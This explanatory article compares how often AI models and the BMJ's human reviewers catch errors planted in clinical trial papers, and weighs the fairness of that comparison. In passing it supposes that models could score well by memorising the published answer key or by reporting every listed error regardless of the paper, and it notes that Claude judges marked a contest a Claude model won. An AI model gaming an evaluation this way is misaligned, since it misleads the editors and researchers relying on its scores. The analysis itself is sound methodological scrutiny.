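# How well GPT and Claude catch errors in medical research papers, compared with human reviewers

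## Errors in clinical trial papers and how often human reviewers catch them

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California reported that fifteen AI models like GPT and Claude found between 53 and 96 percent of the methodological errors that researchers had planted in clinical trial papers. Human reviewers in a 2008 study found about 27 percent, according to a press account of the team's experiment, Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*

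A methodological error is a fault in the way researchers designed, ran or analysed a study. Journals rely on peer review to catch such errors. In peer review, the editor of a medical journal typically sends a submitted paper to a few outside experts before publication. Each expert writes a report and recommends publishing the paper as it stands, publishing it after minor or major revision, or rejecting it. The editor may overrule their advice. Reviewers usually see only the manuscript, not the patients' records or the raw data, so they can only catch errors that are evident from the manuscript itself.

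### What a methodological error does to a trial

The manuscripts in the experiments on human reviewers mostly reported randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike. If doctors chose who got a new drug, they might unintentionally give it to the patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it. Those patients would have done better on either drug, so the new one would seem more effective than it is. Random assignment prevents this because a patient's prospects do not affect which treatment the patient receives. The groups will still differ somewhat by luck, but these differences shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be.

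Randomisation is biased when a patient's health can influence which treatment they get. A hospital might give the new drug to everyone who arrives on a Monday and the old drug to everyone who arrives on a Tuesday, and call this random. A doctor who knows the schedule can ask a frail patient who arrives on Monday to come back on Tuesday, which puts that patient on the old drug. The published paper would still say "randomised" in its title, and only a reader who checks how the researchers assigned patients would notice the problem.

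Losing patients can also distort a trial's results. For example, a trial might compare two groups of 100 patients, one of which takes a drug that has no effect on recovery, and 50 patients recover in each group. If 20 of the patients on the drug who have not recovered leave because of side effects, and the researchers drop them from the analysis, the recovery rate on the drug becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent, against 50 percent in the other group. The drug then appears to help. The standard protection is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whatever happened afterwards. It works only if the researchers also find out what happened to the patients who left. If a paper does not account for its missing patients, readers cannot tell whether losing them distorted the results.

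Other errors occur when authors misinterpret sound data. For example, a trial may show no clear difference between two treatments, but the authors still recommend the new one in the abstract. A doctor who reads only the abstract then gets advice that the trial does not support.

None of these errors proves that a result is false. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, notes in its handbook that a trial with a methodological flaw can still reach an unbiased result, and that it is usually impossible to know how much a flaw has distorted a particular study. Cochrane therefore refers to a trial's "risk of bias". The danger grows when somebody combines many trials to decide whether a treatment works. If the weaker trials tend to overestimate the benefit, the pooled result can make an ineffective treatment look effective, and patients are then treated according to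 recommendations based on that error.

*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* recommends a mnemonic for less experienced reviewers. Its first items are whether patients were allocated at random, whether the staff who enrolled them could foresee the allocation, whether the groups were alike at the start, and whether the researchers followed up enough of the patients. A reader can make most of these basic checks from the methods section and the first table of results, but the guide warns that reviewers are not usually good at them.

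### How researchers score a review

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary manuscript, so researchers measure what share reviewers catch by deliberately adding errors to a published or invented paper. These are called planted errors, and the list of them is the answer key. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a reviewer reports. A false alarm is a reported error that is not an error, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real.

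Suppose a paper has 10 planted errors and a review contains 8 claims. Six of the claims are right, each about a different planted error, so the detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The other 2 are false alarms, so the precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent.

Reviewers can raise their detection rate (the share of errors they find) by accepting lower precision (the share of their claims that are correct), or the reverse. If a paper has 10 errors, a reviewer who makes 50 claims and finds all 10 has a detection rate of 100 percent but a precision of 20 percent, and the editor has to work through 40 groundless complaints. A reviewer who reports only the 2 indisputable errors has perfect precision but a detection rate of 20 percent. Judging a reviewer therefore requires both measures, but for human reviewers mostly only the detection rate has been recorded. The largest experiment on them,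 run by the BMJ, did not include a count of false alarms among its outcome measures.

### The BMJ's experiment with 607 reviewers

The BMJ, formerly the *British Medical Journal*, is a general medical journal that has long run experiments on its own procedures. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, counted the planted errors that 607 of the journal's reviewers noticed in three test papers. The counts came from a randomised trial of reviewer training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) had already published the trial's design and main results in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*.

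Nick Black, a professor of health services research, made the test papers from three published reports of randomised trials. All three trials compared ways of organising clinical work, in areas such as medical records and communication. The team chose these subjects because they matter in every branch of medicine, so a reviewer's specialty would make little difference. They changed the titles and removed the authors' names and anything that revealed where the study took place. They then added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. These included biased randomisation (a major error), no calculation of how many participants the trial needed, failure to analyse by intention to treat, conclusions that the results did not justify, and no ethics committee approval. The team thought the altered papers were so poor that reviewers should recommend rejecting all of them.

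Of the 1,256 reviewers the team considered, just under half agreed to take part. The team randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training or to a control group with none. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop, and another received a package of exercises to do at home. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study and did not receive the usual payment, but the arrangements otherwise resembled the BMJ's normal practice, with a three-week deadline and the journal's standard guidance for reviewers.

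Two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in separately counted the major errors each review caught. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91 (where 1 is perfect agreement), so the results do not depend on how lenient one scorer was.

The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Paper 1, before training | Paper 2, two to three months after training | Paper 3, about six months later |
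|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 (29%) | 2.71 (30%) | 3.0 (33%) |
| No training | similar in all groups | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Self-taught package | similar in all groups | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| Workshop | similar in all groups | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |

These rates cover major errors only and are slightly above the 27 percent quoted in 2026. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. Their results varied a good deal. On the first paper the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found four or five of the nine errors, and a reviewer one below it found one or none.

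The rise from 2.58 to 3.0 in the average number of major errors found came at least partly from weaker reviewers dropping out, so it should not be read as improvement with practice. Reviewers who did only the first review found an average of 2.11 major errors, against 2.67 for those who continued. That difference would account for most of the rise between the first and second papers. The control group also found fewer errors in the second paper than reviewers had found in the first, then more in the third, which suggests that the three papers were not equally hard.

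Biased randomisation was the error that reviewers caught most often in all three papers. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, and fewer than 40 percent of those who did not. Many missed it even though it defeats the purpose of a randomised trial and appears in a part of the paper that guides to reviewing tell people to read closely. Schroter and colleagues specifically say that editors should not expect reviewers to find errors to do with the context of the study. This is probably partly because spotting those errors may require knowledge that the manuscript leaves out, whereas a reader can recognise a biased allocation from its description.

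On the second paper, the trained reviewers found roughly one more of the nine major errors than the control group did. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues allowed for the reviewers' starting scores and the number of comparisons. Two editors also rated the general quality of the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. Quality rose by 0.29 points in the self-taught group compared with the control group, which was less than the 0.4 points the team had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. About four in five of the participants asked, in either kind of training, had thought that their reviews would improve.

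The training did change reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92 percent of the self-taught group and 84 percent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 percent of the control group. On the third paper, the self-taught group was still more likely to recommend rejection than the control group, at 91 percent compared with 74 percent.

These recommendations give a more favourable picture of human reviewers than the detection rates do. On the first paper, before anyone had received training, 70 percent of those who went on to do further reviews recommended rejection, as did 58 percent of those who dropped out. Most reviewers therefore reached the right decision, even though they noticed fewer than a third of the major errors. Their reviews would have served an editor deciding whether to publish reasonably well, unless the editor's reviewer was among the 30 to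 40 percent who did not recommend rejection. They would not have given an author an adequate list of what to repair.

### Two experiments from 1998

Before the BMJ's training trial, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the journal had published a smaller experiment of the same kind in 1998, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, to test whether reviewers do better work when they cannot see who wrote a paper or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found. The experiment is better known for how few weaknesses the reviewers found. The median among the 221 who replied was two, according to HowStuffWorks. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

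For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. The manuscript described a trial in which the drug propranolol, given intravenously, appeared to relieve acute migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors overall. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39 percent, the 67 who asked for revision found 30 percent, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17 percent. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

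Reviewers at two journals, reading five different manuscripts, found between a quarter and just over a third of the serious errors. These rates are similar, but the researchers chose which errors to plant and how plainly to write them, and different choices could have produced a much higher or lower rate. The rate was much lower in an experiment with another sort of error. In that experiment, 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, according to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. On average, each reader found about two.

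### Why reviewers miss errors

Lack of time may be one reason reviewers miss errors, but the BMJ trial gives this explanation only limited, indirect support. Reviewing is a side task for people with clinics, laboratories and students. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that the average review in the trial took about 117 minutes with training and 109 minutes without it, which is not long for a paper with fourteen errors. The trial did not assign reviewers to spend different amounts of time, so it is still unknown how many more errors they would have found with twice as long. Training did not significantly change the time reviewers took, yet trained reviewers found more errors in the second paper. All the groups also spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones without finding fewer errors in it. Reviewers could evidently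 improve somewhat without spending more time.

Reviewers may also miss errors because nobody has asked them to look for errors specifically. The BMJ's reviewers received the journal's ordinary guidance, and an ordinary review covers the importance of the question and the clarity of the argument as well as the methods. A thoughtful page about the importance of the topic is a useful part of a review, but it doesn't count towards the number of errors caught.

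The trial of training comes closest to testing whether reviewers miss errors mainly because they lack direction. Both kinds of training taught reviewers how to appraise a randomised trial critically and told them what the BMJ's editors wanted. The gain from a day of training was one more error caught out of nine, which is smaller than one would expect if lack of direction were most of the problem. However, the team taught reviewers a skill and then, months later, sent them a paper with only the usual guidance. It did not compare reviewers who were explicitly told to list every methodological flaw with reviewers who were not.

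Later work has not changed these conclusions much. Cochrane pooled ten studies of reviewer training, covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, and concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods. Longer training may help more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, but those reviewers had chosen to get that training and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

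Some of the shortfall could come from the experiments themselves. Reviewers who know that a paper is part of a study, and that no real author is waiting for the answer, may put in less effort, or they may put in more because they know someone is marking their work. Schroter and colleagues raise both possibilities and cannot say which dominates. A few of their reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. Some assumed that the paper must be good because it had already been published, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and searched harder for errors. Godlee and colleagues had a partial check on this problem, since one of their five groups received the paper through the journal's normal channels and did not know about the experiment. Scores were low in every group, so knowing about the study is unlikely to explain them.

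Reviewers tend to explain the errors they missed by saying that they stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. A reviewer who finds that the randomisation is broken, for example, doesn't need to criticise the sample size as well. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have done this, but they did not test it. Researchers could test it directly and simply by asking half of the reviewers, after they have given their verdict, to go back and list everything else that is wrong.

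Their data suggest that stopping early was not the main reason for the low scores. Reviewers who recommended rejection listed more errors than those who did not, although they were the ones with a reason to stop. Baxt and his colleagues saw the same pattern at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Early stopping may still have been common, because careful readers are more likely both to spot a fatal flaw and to report several others, and each of them may have left some out. But it cannot explain the low scores of reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They passed over flaws that should have led to rejection, and a reviewer who asks for revisions has every reason to list whatever needs revising.

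At least one reviewer stopped listing errors once she had found enough to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, described her part in a BMJ experiment in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She was answering Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, who had written that he sent a paper with eight deliberate errors to 300 reviewers and that none of them found more than five. Apart from the number of reviewers, this matches the experiment by Godlee and her colleagues. Greenhalgh, who did not know that the paper was a test, told the editors that it was unpublishable and probably always would be. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted more detail for the authors, but they never asked. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. She also objects to treating a review as an exercise in spotting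 errors, when in her view it is a work of interpretation and judgement. Her review can have scored at most three out of eight, although it gave the editors everything they needed to reject the paper.

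## The 2026 experiment with 15 AI models

Rust's team gave AI models the test that the BMJ had given its reviewers, starting with the same three manuscripts. The researchers, based in Canada, Singapore and the United States, posted their results in late October 2026 on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that journals have not yet reviewed. The medical journalist Гоменюк (2026) described the experiment in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, published on the Russian science site N + 1 on 30 October. Geekweek Interia covered it in Poland by 12 November and also mentioned a report in *Science*.

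### Old manuscripts and new ones

Because the experiment reused the BMJ's manuscripts, the AI models and the 607 human reviewers read the same papers with the same errors. But the papers are old enough that the text the models were trained on could include the original trial reports and the 2008 article that discusses the planted errors. A model might then score well by remembering the papers as they were before the errors were added.

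The team therefore made a second set from randomised trials published in 2026 and planted the same 14 types of error in them. According to Гоменюк, this was to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the material. A model can't have memorised a paper published after its training data ended. It could still have memorised the 2008 list of errors and look for the same ones in a new paper, but this is probably a small advantage, since any course on clinical trials warns about most of the known errors on the list.

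### How the team scored the reviews

Suppose, for example, that a trial randomised 240 patients and the original paper analyses all 240 in their assigned groups. To plant an error, a researcher rewrites the methods section so that the analysis covers only the 198 patients who finished their treatment. The answer key used for scoring then lists failure to analyse by intention to treat as an error.

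A reviewer who objects to leaving out the 42 patients who stopped treatment has found the error. Asking for "more detail on the statistics" doesn't count, even though the comment points to the right paragraph. Some comments are harder to score, such as a question about how many patients dropped out and why, with no objection to their exclusion. Somebody has to decide whether that is close enough.

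Other errors are omissions. For example, the researcher deletes the sentence that reports ethics approval. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know what a trial report should contain.

In the BMJ's trial, two researchers compared the reviews with the list of errors by hand. Rust's team instead used two AI judges, Fable 5 and Opus 5, which scored every review against a fixed answer key without being told which model had written it. Both judges are Anthropic's Claude models, as is Claude Opus 5.5, which came first. Even without the models' names, the judges could have been more generous to reviews written in a style like their own. The fixed key limits this problem because a judge only decides whether a comment identifies a particular error and does not rate the review as a whole. Any favouritism would mostly affect borderline comments, so it might explain a gap of a few points between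 two AI models, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the best models and human reviewers.

This kind of score counts only the errors in the key, so a model gets no credit for noticing a real flaw that was already in the original paper and no penalty for groundless complaints. Гоменюк gives no count of false alarms, so the models' precision is unknown. The article also omits the models' instructions. A model told to list every methodological flaw has an easier task than one told to write an ordinary review.

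### Detection rates

Even the weakest of the 15 models found more than half of the planted errors. The table converts the reported rates into the average number of errors a reviewer would find in a paper with 14.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Errors found out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 13.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | 12.0 |
| Lowest-scoring AI model | 53% | 7.4 |
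| Human reviewers in the 2008 study | about 27% | 3.8 |

At 96 percent, Opus 5.5 would miss about one error in every two papers. Гоменюк does not specify whether the scores for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna come from the old manuscripts, the new ones or both.

The two press accounts give different figures for the top of the range. Geekweek Interia puts it at 96 percent and adds that Opus 5.5 reached up to 99 percent on the newer papers. Гоменюк gives a range of 53 to 99 percent, with 99 percent being Opus 5.5's score on serious errors. Both descriptions of the 99 percent figure would be correct if Opus 5.5 found 99 percent of the serious errors in the newer papers, but neither account reports this.

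If Opus 5.5 found 99 percent of all the errors in the new manuscripts, it did at least as well on papers it was unlikely to have seen in training, so memory of the old manuscripts can't be the main reason for its success. If the 99 percent covers only serious errors, it should not be compared with an overall score of 96 percent, because serious errors may be easier to spot. Even then, a model that relied on remembering the old manuscripts would be unlikely to find nearly all the serious errors in new ones. This reasoning applies only to Opus 5.5. A weaker model might have depended more on memory, and checking that would require its separate scores on the two sets.

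Most of the BMJ's reviewers did worse than the weakest AI model, but the stronger ones found about half of the major errors, which was as good as that model or better. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment with nine planted errors in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none. An editor who relies on a single reviewer has a fair chance of getting one who misses this many.

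### Time per paper

The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper. Reviewers in the BMJ's trial spent a little under two hours on each paper, so the slowest model was about seven times as fast as they were and the fastest nearly 80 times as fast. Гоменюк does not report which model had which time, so it is unclear whether the slower models found more errors.

AI models could save a journal more waiting time than working time. The BMJ gave its reviewers three weeks to do those two hours of work. An editor could have an AI model's comments on the day a manuscript arrived, before deciding whether to send it to reviewers. Geekweek Interia also suggests that the models could greatly speed up the assessment of manuscripts, but adds that medical publishers would have to change their procedures before using them on a large scale.

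### Conclusions drawn from the results

Geekweek Interia concludes in the summary at the top of its article that relying only on humans for peer review is becoming dangerous and unethical. The summary does not attribute this judgement to Rust's team. It bases the claim on flaws that AI found in papers from renowned journals. Unlike the errors used to measure detection rates, these flaws were not planted, so someone who knows the subject has to check each one before it counts as an error.

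The ethical argument is that if a check that takes a few minutes catches many errors that reviewers miss, a journal that doesn't use it is accepting a risk to patients that it could easily reduce. This supports adding AI models to peer review, but not removing the human reviewers.

The strength of the argument depends on how often finding the extra errors would change what a journal publishes. Most of the BMJ's reviewers recommended rejecting the test papers, so a longer list of errors would often have left the decision unchanged. An AI model could make more difference to a paper that is sound apart from one serious flaw, because a reviewer who misses that flaw has no other reason to reject the paper. Manuscripts with 14 planted errors each don't test that situation directly.

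Гоменюк is much more cautious and compares the models to a word processor's spell checker. Гоменюк thinks they can draw authors' attention to matters such as biased allocation, ethics approval and how the authors estimated a treatment's effect, but that they cannot fully replace reviewers. Гоменюк also points out that an error in a paper does not prove that the study itself was seriously flawed.

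That last point is true of only some of the planted errors. If a paper doesn't mention ethics approval, the researchers may have obtained it and forgotten to report it, in which case they can add a sentence. If they failed to analyse by intention to treat, they can usually redo the analysis, provided they kept track of the patients who left. Biased randomisation is much worse, because the trial is over and rewriting the paper can't make the groups comparable. A detection rate counts each of these as one error. The comparison with a spelling checker is reasonable for a missing ethics statement, but it understates the value of catching biased randomisation.

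## Whether the comparison with human reviewers is fair

The claim that AI models catch more errors than human scientists rests on comparing 96 percent with 27 percent. The comparison is fair only if the models and the reviewers did much the same task, on papers equally new to them, and were scored equally strictly. None of these conditions holds exactly, though some of the differences are too small to matter.

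### The task

The BMJ's reviewers wrote ordinary reviews for an editor. They knew that the papers were part of a study, but Geekweek Interia reports that they did not know the papers contained deliberate errors. If a reviewer noticed a flaw but thought it too minor to mention, the flaw counted as missed.

Neither press account of Rust's experiment gives the instructions the models received. If the team asked the models for a list of flaws rather than a review, they had an easier task than the human reviewers. A prompt that named the kinds of error to look for would have come close to giving the models the answers.

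The training in the BMJ's trial gives a rough idea of how much human reviewers gain from better direction. According to Cochrane, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine major errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of about six percentage points. An explicit instruction to list everything might help more than a workshop held months earlier. But even if it doubled the human rate, reviewers would find 54 percent of the errors, about as many as the weakest of the 15 models. To match Claude Opus 5.5, they would have to find about three and a half times as many errors as they do now.

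More time might also help reviewers. In the BMJ's trial, they spent an average of a little under two hours on a paper, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Some must therefore have finished in well under an hour.

Comparing AI models with ordinary peer reviews is fair when an editor wants to know whether a model would catch errors that the journal's reviewers now miss, because ordinary reviews are what journals get. The comparison doesn't show whether models are better at finding errors than people who are trying to find them all.

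### One AI model against several reviewers

Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, and one may notice what another misses. Suppose each reviewer has a 27 percent chance of reporting any given error, regardless of what the others report. The chance that one reviewer misses it is 0.73, and the chance that two both miss it is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, so two reviewers together would find 47 percent of the errors. A group of *n* reviewers would find a share of 1 − 0.73ⁿ, which is 61 percent for three. It would take 11 reviewers to exceed Opus 5.5's 96 percent. The weakest AI model found 53 percent, which is more than two reviewers would find but less than three would.

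This calculation overstates how many errors several reviewers would find together, because it assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of reporting each easy error and a 4 percent chance of reporting each hard one. The average is still 27 percent, but extra reviewers now help less, because they mostly find the same easy errors again and rarely find the hard ones.

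| Number of reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 47% | 41% |
| 3 | 61% | 50% |
| 11 | 97% | 68% |

In the second case, it would take 62 reviewers to reach 96 percent. The split is invented, but any variation in difficulty raises the number of reviewers needed. The errors in the BMJ study did vary in difficulty, since Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error.

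If an editor picks reviewers at random, differences in their skill don't change the average result for a panel, but they make results vary more from panel to panel. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one major error or none, so a journal that uses two reviewers would have roughly a 1 in 16 chance of getting two who perform that poorly. An editor who pairs a clinician with a statistician might do better than the formula predicts, because the two would tend to miss different errors.

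Anyone who still has the BMJ's reviews could count the errors that pairs and trios of reviewers found between them, instead of using the formula. *Keep calm and carry on* reports at least 418 reviewers for each paper, which is enough to draw thousands of random pairs and trios.

Three ordinary reviewers would thus roughly match the weakest AI model and fall well short of the best ones. But if an instruction to list every flaw doubled the human rate to 54 percent, three reviewers could together find up to 90 percent of the errors, which would bring them much closer to the best models. Nobody knows whether the instruction would have that effect, so the experiment can't show that the best models beat a panel of reviewers who were given it.

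### Whether the models had seen the test

The BMJ put the three test papers on its website with the 2004 article, along with a description of the deliberate errors. A model trained on text from the web may therefore have seen both the altered papers and that description, which would help it more than having seen the original trials. A high score on these papers alone would be weak evidence that the model can find errors on its own.

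Using manuscripts from 2026 avoids most of this problem, because their answer key was not public when the models were trained. The training data might still include details of the trials themselves, such as plans to assign patients by computer and analyse all of them, because researchers usually register a trial before it starts and many publish the full plan.

Web access during the test would matter more. A model that found the published original of a 2026 paper could compare the two versions, which is far easier than reviewing one alone. A few of the BMJ's reviewers found the originals of their papers. Гоменюк does not say whether the models could search the web.

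A model that had learned the BMJ's list of errors could still use it as a checklist for the new papers. It would have to read each paper to identify which items applied, unless it reported all 14 errors in every trial, which a score based only on the answer key would reward. Rust's team could test for this by giving the models the 2026 papers without the planted errors and counting how often they still report those errors. Planting new types of error would show whether the models' skill extends beyond the list.

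### Claude models as judges

Two Claude models scored a contest that another Claude model won by two percentage points. Some AI judges favour their own writing (self-preference), and some favour the writing of related models (family preference). Both biases are hard to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better.

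*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six AI judges unrelated to that model. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model, which suggests that AI judges favour models from their own family.

Other studies found weaker evidence that models favor their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a model's output wins when a larger model from its own family judges it and when other judges do. With the family judge, the win rate was 3.80 percent higher for Google's Gemma and 2.63 percent higher for Meta's LLaMA, but 2.78 percent lower for Alibaba's Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant family preference in any of three families after adjusting for the quality of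 the answers and the other judges' assessments. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, toward judging the model's own family more harshly.

Family preference is therefore common but not universal, and often small. Even a small preference could have put the Claude model Opus 5.5 first in Rust's table, because it leads GPT-6.1 Sol by only about 0.3 of an error in a paper with 14. But family preference can't explain the gap between AI models and people, because the same Claude judges gave 94 percent to GPT-6.1 Sol, which is made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

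It would be a bigger problem for the comparison if the AI models that marked the reviews were lenient towards all AI-written text. The 27 percent comes from the earlier research on the BMJ's reviewers, in which people marked the human reviews, possibly to a different standard from the one the AI models applied to the AI reviews.

The fixed answer key largely limits any such leniency to borderline comments but does not rule it out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that Pombal and colleagues found judges favoring models from their own family even when working from a set list of criteria. The key also can't correct for length, since a long review contains more comments and so has more chances to match an item.

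Only extremely lenient marking could account for the result. If one in five of the matches credited to Opus 5.5 were undeserved, its detection rate would fall from 96 to about 77 percent, still nearly three times the human figure. Two people could check the marking in a few days by marking a sample of the AI reviews by hand, as two researchers did for the BMJ. Having a judge from another company mark the same reviews would show whether the order of the top models holds.

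### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. Suppose a researcher changes a trial's methods section to say that a nurse assigned patients by the day of the week, but leaves a sentence in the discussion praising the computer-generated allocation. A reader can notice the contradiction without knowing why allocation by weekday is a problem. Authors who really had assigned patients this way would probably have described it consistently.

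The BMJ's reviewers could use the same traces and still missed most of the errors, so the traces alone don't make the comparison on the old papers unfair. But they could favour the models if the models are particularly good at comparing distant parts of a text. A person who reads the discussion an hour after the methods may have forgotten exactly how the trial assigned its patients.

Detection rates for each type of error would help show whether the models succeed mainly by spotting contradictions. Some of the planted errors are omissions, such as a missing sample size calculation, and a careful deletion creates no contradiction. If the models found omissions as often as altered passages, contradictions could not be the main reason for their success.

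The test papers were also unusually bad. Schroter and colleagues note that the BMJ would not normally send its reviewers papers this poor, and some reviewers who noticed the tampering looked harder for errors. A model might also look harder when a paper has 14 flaws. It could then do worse on a typical submission, where the methods are sound apart from one serious error.

Natural errors avoid these problems but are harder to score, because nobody has a full list of them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used papers that had been withdrawn after being published online. This method tests models on real errors, but only on those that somebody had already noticed.

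Human reviewers' detection rates also depend on factors unrelated to the errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers found more errors in the version that showed no difference and rated the methods higher in the version that showed a benefit, although the methods were identical. The 27 percent figure is therefore specific to the BMJ's three papers. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with AI models to see whether a positive result makes them less critical too.

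### The age of the human baseline

Schroter and colleagues published their detailed analysis of the errors in 2008, but the human reviews are older than that. The BMJ accepted the main report of the trial in November 2003, so the reviewers had finished their work by then, almost 23 years before Rust's team posted its results.

Reviewers today may do better than the BMJ's reviewers did. When the BMJ's reviewers did their work, the latest version of CONSORT, the standard checklist of what a report of a randomised trial must state, dated from 2001. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* lists further updates in 2010 and 2025. Someone who has used the checklist for years might be quicker to notice a missing sample size calculation.

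The rate at which human reviewers catch errors may also have changed little, or even fallen. Cochrane found that reminders to use a checklist have little effect, which suggests that a better checklist alone does not make a better reviewer, and the growing number of submissions has put reviewers under more strain. Reviewers today could plausibly catch 35 or 40 percent of errors, but a rate close to that of the best AI models would be surprising.

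The choice of reviewers is a more serious limitation than their age. Only 48 percent of those the BMJ considered took part, and Schroter and colleagues accept that they may not have been typical. Some had postgraduate training in statistics or epidemiology, and the team spread them evenly across its three groups. An average over all the reviewers is a poor guide to how the best-qualified would do, yet a journal worried about a trial's methods would send it to a statistician. "Human scientists" is therefore too broad a description of this baseline.

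### The claim that survives, and a test of the rest

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the headlines make. When a report of a randomised trial contains 14 common flaws, current AI models report more of them than the average BMJ reviewer did in an ordinary review more than twenty years ago. The best models probably report more than three such reviewers would combined. Problems with the judges or with memorisation would have to be implausibly large to overturn this. The experiment does not show that AI models outperform qualified people asked to find every error, or that their lead would be as large on errors that authors make by accident.

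To test those claims, researchers would need a new group of people to review the 2026 manuscripts. Half would receive a journal's usual guidance, and the other half would be told to list every methodological flaw they could find. The AI models would get the same two sets of instructions. Some manuscripts would contain no planted errors, to show how often the humans and the models raise false alarms. Graders would then mark every review against the same key without knowing who wrote it, ideally after someone had put the reviews into a uniform format.

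Such a study could be smaller than the BMJ's trial, which had 607 reviewers. If scores varied as much as they did in that trial, about 50 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of one error out of nine. Including some statisticians would show how much expertise matters, and the researchers could combine the reviews in pairs and trios to measure what a panel finds.

*Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, already compares AI models with people as reviewers of papers submitted to journals. Its co-authors include Sara Schroter, who led the BMJ's original trial. Such a comparison doesn't depend on the 2008 figures, but real submissions come without a list of known errors, so it can't provide a detection rate to compare with the 96 percent. Any new trial would also have to make sure that the human reviewers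 don't ask an AI model for help, a problem the BMJ didn't face in 2003.

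## Other planted-error tests and why their results differ

Another experiment from October 2026 found much lower detection rates than Rust's team did. For *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 scientific articles and asked four AI models to review them. The best model caught 121 of the 200 flaws (60.5 percent), and the worst caught 34 (17.0 percent). Hamroun's best model did only slightly better than the weakest of Rust's 15 models, which found 53 percent.

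All 200 articles appeared in 2026 in 20 journals of general science, life science and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two of the models were proprietary and two were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model wrote a peer-review report on each article.

Hamroun also had the four models review the 200 articles without the planted flaws. Of those 800 reviews, 605 (75.6 percent) recommended major revision or rejection. One model made that recommendation for all 200 articles and another for only 35, so the other two must have made it in 370 of their 400 reviews. Three of the four models thus objected to nearly every article, and an editor could learn little from their verdicts about which papers to worry about.

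Hamroun counts the harsh verdicts against the models because the articles had already passed review at leading journals. This is only partly convincing, because The BMJ's reviewers missed most of the planted errors in their test papers, so published articles may well contain serious flaws that nobody noticed. The disagreement between the models is stronger evidence against them. They read the same articles, and 35 and 200 can't both be close to the number that needed major revision.

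### Scores in the other tests

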